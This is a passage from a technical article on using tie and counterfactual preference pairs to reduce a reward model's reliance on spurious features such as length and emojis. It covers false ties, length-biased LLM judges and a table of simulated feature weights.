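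Using 300 ties instead of 750 alongside 5,000 ordinary pairs cuts the number of ties by 60% but shortens training by only about 8%. Ranking the ties also requires the developer to build the whole pool first and to have a model trained on the ordinary pairs. Selection would save more work if people had to check ties by hand, since they would need to check only the highest-ranked ones.

### When the responses are not equally good

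Ties are useful only if someone can tell that two responses are equally good, but small errors do little harm. Moya and colleagues simulated near-ties in which the average squared difference was 0.1 for quality and 5 for the spurious features. These near-ties still reduced the spurious weights and moved the quality weights closer to their correct values.

Adding randomly labeled pairs can make the model rely more on the spurious feature relative to quality if the responses in those pairs also differ widely in quality. Suppose that 25% of the pairs in the two-feature example have random labels, and that their responses have an average squared difference of 5 in both quality and the spurious feature. The quality weight falls from 0.406 without these pairs to 0.162 with them, while the spurious weight falls only from 0.156 to 0.114.

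Ranking by margin increases this risk. If a pool contains some false ties, a large margin may reflect a real difference in quality, so the highest-ranked pairs could include a disproportionate number of false ties. *Selective Tie Learning* avoided this problem in its pools by changing only details it had defined as irrelevant.

A biased judge would introduce a more systematic error. Suppose an LLM judge scores a response as its quality plus *b* times its length. When the judge calls two responses equal, the longer one must be worse in quality by *b* times the difference in length. With a length difference of *L*, the model's margin on such a pair is

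$$\beta L\,(w_{\text{length}} - b\,w_{\text{quality}})$$

Random labels pull this margin towards zero, and the margin is zero when the length weight is *b* times the quality weight. Training on the judge's ties therefore makes the model trade quality for length at the same rate as the judge. If the same judge also labelled the ordinary pairs, the ties would not change the bias. The judge would also reject the genuine ties the developer needs most, those in which only the length differs, because it would rate the longer response as better.

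An even split in human votes can also mislead, because it may reflect diverging preferences instead of equal quality. Treating such pairs as ties keeps the model's odds between the two answers near the reference model's. That may be acceptable when half of users want a long answer and half want a short one. It is less acceptable when some annotators reward a correct refusal and others reward an unsafe answer, because random labels would weaken a preference the developer wants to keep.

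A "same quality" rating is better evidence of a tie than a split between forced choices, especially if several annotators give it independently. HelpSteer3-Preference lacks this evidence because its scale had no zero. Annotators who share a bias could still agree on a false tie, so a developer would want to check whether the longer response in those pairs tends to be worse.

### Pairs that vary one known feature

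A developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by building counterfactual pairs, in which the second response is a copy of the first with one feature changed, such as its length or its emojis. The claim that two responses are equally good is easier to defend when only one feature differs between them. The emoji ties are counterfactual pairs, and *Selective Tie Learning* cites earlier work by Hyeonji Kim, Sujeong Oh and Sanghack Lee that uses such pairs to counter length bias.

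The label on such a pair matters as much as its content. The next table shows the effect of adding different kinds of pairs to the two-feature example, using the same small-margin approximation. The added pairs always make up 25% of the data and, unless noted otherwise, vary as much as the ordinary ones.

| Added pairs | Spurious weight (× 2/β) | Quality weight (× 2/β) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.156 | 0.406 |
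| Only quality differs, better response chosen | 0.137 | 0.438 |
| Only the spurious feature differs, random labels | 0.103 | 0.438 |
| As above, with five times the variance | 0.043 | 0.474 |
| Only the spurious feature differs, response with less of it always chosen | −0.240 | 0.644 |

Pairs matched on the spurious feature help a little because they provide evidence about quality alone. Random labels reduce the spurious weight more directly. Always choosing the response with less of the feature goes too far here and teaches the model to avoid the feature. A developer could add fewer of these pairs, but would then have to find the right number for each feature, whereas random labels push the weight towards zero whether it is positive or negative.

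Random labels also protect against side effects of rewriting. If a language model shortens every answer and the short version is always chosen, any phrase that the rewriting model tends to add will predict the label too. With random labels, those phrases appear equally often in chosen and rejected responses. But randomisation doesn't help when a rewrite changes an answer's quality, because the pair is then treated as a tie even though one response is better.

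Counterfactual pairs correct only the features that someone thought to vary. For example, ties that differ only in length don't directly discourage flattery. To cover unnamed features, Moya and colleagues suggest tie-like pairs that combine material from different prompts, which vary many features at once. Two answers to other questions, for instance, might be equally useless as replies to the bread question but differ in length, tone and layout. It is an open question whether indifference between two irrelevant answers would carry over to relevant ones. The hotel and emoji experiments don't address it because the researchers chose every feature they changed.
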